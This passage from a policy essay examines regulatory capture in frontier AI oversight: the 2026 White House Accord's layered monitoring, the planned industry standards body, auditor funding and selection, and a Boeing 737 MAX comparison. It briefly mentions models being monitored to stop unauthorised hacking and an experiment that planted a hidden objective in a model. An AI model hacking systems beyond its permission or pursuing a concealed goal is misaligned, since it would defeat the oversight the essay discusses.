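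The American proposals focus on catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) prioritises cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and self-improving AI. Critics object that a system focused on dangerous models neglects harms from the use of ordinary ones. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI safety has overlooked addiction and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people no longer practise. A model could pass every hacking and weapons test and still make a student less able to write or a lonely person more dependent on it.

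In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) also criticize rules that cover only a few frontier companies, because AI depends on data brokers, cloud services, search engines and app stores, and American law has left many problems in those markets unsolved. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would handle competition and data protection as well as safety tests.

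A narrow list of harms can suit a small office, but it is a problem when no other public body has the staff or data to cover the rest. Researchers studying dependence on chatbots, for example, need records of how people use them over months, and the companies hold those records.

### What evaluators test

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves the choice of tests mainly to the companies. President Trump and six companies signed this one-page voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control:

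- the company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and stops them from hacking systems they should not touch;
- an internal team checks that this monitoring works;
- an external auditor or evaluator checks it again;
- an independent committee of the company's board oversees the results and makes sure that staff fix any problems.

The Accord does not prescribe a common testing method or provide for a government-appointed auditor. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards.

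Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to create a permanent standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the details come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), which reports a target launch date of late 2026 or early 2027.

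Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* (2026) relays plans for SAFA to write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, define what the companies' voluntary promises mean in practice, and support outside organisations that test models before release. The planners were still debating whether SAFA should test models itself, and some thought CAISI lacked the resources to test them thoroughly.

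The planners are modeling SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates the American brokerage firms that fund it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, but SAFA would start without any government supervisor. The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The order stalled after public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026).

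One part of the industry asked for government supervision, and another part helped prevent it. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. 李 adds that SAFA would set the criteria for which models need an assessment, and that some in the industry fear this could keep out competitors, especially developers of open models.

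South Korea offers a smaller example of companies helping to write a test and then running it. Under a science ministry programme, the country's AI industry association has launched a forum to draft safety and reliability standards. ZDNet Korea reports that the association also runs a certification scheme with two companies, Suresoft Technologies and Selectstar, and plans to link it to the forum's standards. Academics take part, and the forum starts from international standards, so companies can't simply invent their own. But the association has a reason to prefer standards its members can meet.

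### What the public learns

In 2026 the South Korean government approved voluntary AI ethics principles that encourage companies to disclose where they obtained copyrighted or other protected training material and how they used it. Korea JoongAng Daily (2026) quotes unnamed people in the industry who objected that training data gives companies a competitive advantage and that the disclosure passage could influence future regulation. The passage is in the approved text, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

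Training data can help investigators find the cause of a latent risk, as it did in an experiment where Anthropic planted an objective in a model. A public description of the data's sources would reveal much less than the data itself, but an evaluator could use it to decide what to request.

The Japanese group on AI risk withheld its secretariat's papers for all three meetings it held between August and October 2026. Its rules make publication the norm but allow exceptions if disclosure could harm someone's interests, or if the chairman or whoever submitted a paper considers secrecy necessary. The website gives no reason for withholding the papers, and the minutes record only that the members held a discussion. 日本時事新聞 therefore could not find out who wanted to add or remove which risk.

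The secretariat consists of two ministries and the Japanese AI Safety Institute, so companies may not have asked for the secrecy. But it still prevents anyone from checking whether companies influenced the list. The government plans to publish the revised guidelines in late March 2027, when it will be late to object to the categories.

*The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) criticises the White House Accord because no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. The Accord doesn't require reports to the public either. OpenAI's framework is better on reporting because companies would have to publish the findings of government evaluations and explain how they responded, although they could redact their own safety reports to protect security and trade secrets.

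### What follows from a bad result

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory CAISI evaluations for the most capable models, once the centre has enough expertise and staff. The centre could recommend countermeasures but could not "approve or block deployments". If it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

A deadline protects companies from an office that never finishes its work. But it also means that models are released before their evaluations are complete when the office has too few staff to finish on time. OpenAI wants Congress to fund the centre properly first, which would make this less likely. Google DeepMind's chief executive at the time, Demis Hassabis, suggested in July that companies submit models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days would be too short for a trial like the one with biology novices.

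OpenAI also wants the federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks. This would spare companies from following several sets of rules. But New York's law sets maximum penalties, while OpenAI proposes "enforceable consequences" without giving an amount.

The Accord's signatories have agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by then. The White House did not announce a penalty for missing these dates.

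| Arrangement | Who sets the tests | Who chooses the outside examiner | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The companies | Each company | Each company |
| OpenAI's proposed framework | CAISI | CAISI tests the model; the developer hires a separate auditor | The developer |
| Planned standards authority | The authority | Undecided; the authority would set auditors' qualifications | Not announced |
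| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, within the code's requirements | The developer; the Commission can also appoint experts | The developer or the Commission |

### The Boeing comparison

The strongest case for fearing regulatory capture doesn't depend on bad intentions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed aircraft manufacturers' employees to check on its behalf whether parts of a design meet its safety rules. The manufacturer pays these employees, and they know its products much better than the agency does.

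The FAA delegated more and more of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing itself. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing's employees were at first responsible for 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 for 79 of 91. Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus already had a similar aircraft on the market.

The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down using readings from a single sensor. Boeing first told the FAA that the software would move the tail's stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds, but key FAA engineers did not know the full extent of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

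Congressional investigators later published a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did the delegated checks, in which 39% of respondents reported what they saw as undue pressure. Even without a bribe, an employee in this position can be lenient because the launch date is close, colleagues are waiting, and the agency will probably accept the result.

Oversight of frontier AI looks weaker than oversight of aviation in several respects. The FAA had decades of experience, detailed standards and the legal power to ground aircraft, and it still missed the danger. The American AI centre has a small staff and no power to stop a release, and there is no agreed way to prove that a model is safe. It also relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models, so an evaluator who embarrasses a company may lose access to its future ones.

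Companies can reply that a government without their cooperation would see much less. It could test only released products and models with public weights, and it would lack the inside information that helped CAISI and the British institute test OpenAI's products. Aviation partly supports this. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that taking back all the work the agency had delegated would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. When Congress reformed the system in 2020, it kept delegation but gave the agency more control over which company employees do the checks and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems.

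The comparison with Boeing also fails in important ways. The FAA delegated part of its power to approve aircraft, whereas CAISI has no such power over models to delegate. American and British evaluators run their own attacks on models, so they depend less on a company's paperwork than the FAA did. People at Boeing knew about the changes to MCAS, so better disclosure might have prevented the MAX crashes. A latent risk in an AI model may be unknown to everyone, including the developer, in which case disclosure alone cannot reveal it.

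The reply therefore justifies cooperating with companies, but not letting them set the conditions. Evaluators can learn from a developer's engineers without letting the developer choose the tests, edit the findings or decide whether a warning matters.

### Reducing the conflicts of interest

#### Money and auditors

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, two former government AI officials and a colleague compare AI companies that pay their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their investments before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that honestly gave a poor rating risked losing the customer. The three recommend that AI companies not fund decisions about what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies could instead pay for shared testing equipment and software.

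Another option is a levy fixed by law, which a company could not withhold after an unwelcome result. A 0.1% levy on one developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million, twice the American centre's budget. The industry could still lobby Congress to lower the levy.

Paying auditors from independent funds does less good if the company chooses the auditor. Suppose an auditor correctly fails an unsafe company 70% of the time. If the company secretly tries three equally good auditors and publishes only the best report, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, compared with 30% for a single auditor, assuming the auditors' mistakes are independent. A public body could prevent this by assigning auditors or by requiring companies to register every audit before it begins.

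Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI would certify the organisations that carry out periodic technical assessments, but developers would still hire the auditors who check each year whether they follow the rules. Elon Musk has proposed that competing developers test one another's models. Competitors have the necessary skills and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate those faults and to learn trade secrets.

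#### Publication and staff

A right to publish helps only if the exceptions are narrow. METR's agreement with Anthropic is a good example because it lets METR say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Someone other than the company or the evaluator should settle serious disputes, ideally someone with a security clearance, since some findings could help an attacker.

Rules on staff movement are harder to get right. The Council on Foreign Relations article says expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies, so a ban on hiring from them would leave the government with too few specialists. OpenAI suggests temporary government jobs for experienced AI researchers. They would bring current knowledge into government, but a researcher who expects to return to a company may hesitate to offend it.

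A small group of experts also holds several roles. Asianet Newsable names Paul Christiano, a CAISI adviser who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, as a possible scientific adviser to SAFA. Another is Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, which evaluates the companies that would create the authority. 李 notes that the planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. These overlapping roles are a good reason for public declarations of interest, for staff to stay out of decisions about recent employers, and for evaluators to sell shares in the companies they examine, although they are not evidence of bias.

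#### Outsiders and the law

Academics and civil society groups can raise risks that companies and security agencies leave off their lists. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work inside companies, recommends that lawmakers work with these groups as well as industry to write standards into legislation, with real consequences for breaking them. Otherwise, courts and officials may come to treat whatever companies already do as compliance. Outside groups may need funding to take part, since a developer can assign several lawyers to every draft of a rule, while a charity may have only one employee working on AI. Governments could pay for these groups' time and give some researchers access to models.

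The American Super Intelligence Force plans to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations for its report, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Consulting them could widen the list of risks, especially if the force publishes what each group asked for and explains what it rejected.

None of these remedies can make an unwilling company grant access. The state needs a legal power to compel access, such as the one the European Commission already has. Australia's planned regulator would enforce a duty on frontier developers to allow independent evaluations, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet decided which models to cover or when the rules will start.

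Sceptics of a central regulator warn that giving it more power also makes it more valuable to capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that other groups besides AI companies would try to capture it. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could use the regulator to protect their jobs or profits from AI. Parliament can reduce this danger by limiting the regulator's power to defined risks and requiring it to publish reasons that a court can review.

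The United States has already acted against AI models without such a law, by imposing export controls on Anthropic's models. Ramzanali and Lenhart criticise the controls as an improvised use of rules meant for other purposes, which ended in informal negotiations. A clear statute would make it easier to see whether officials had treated one company more leniently than another.
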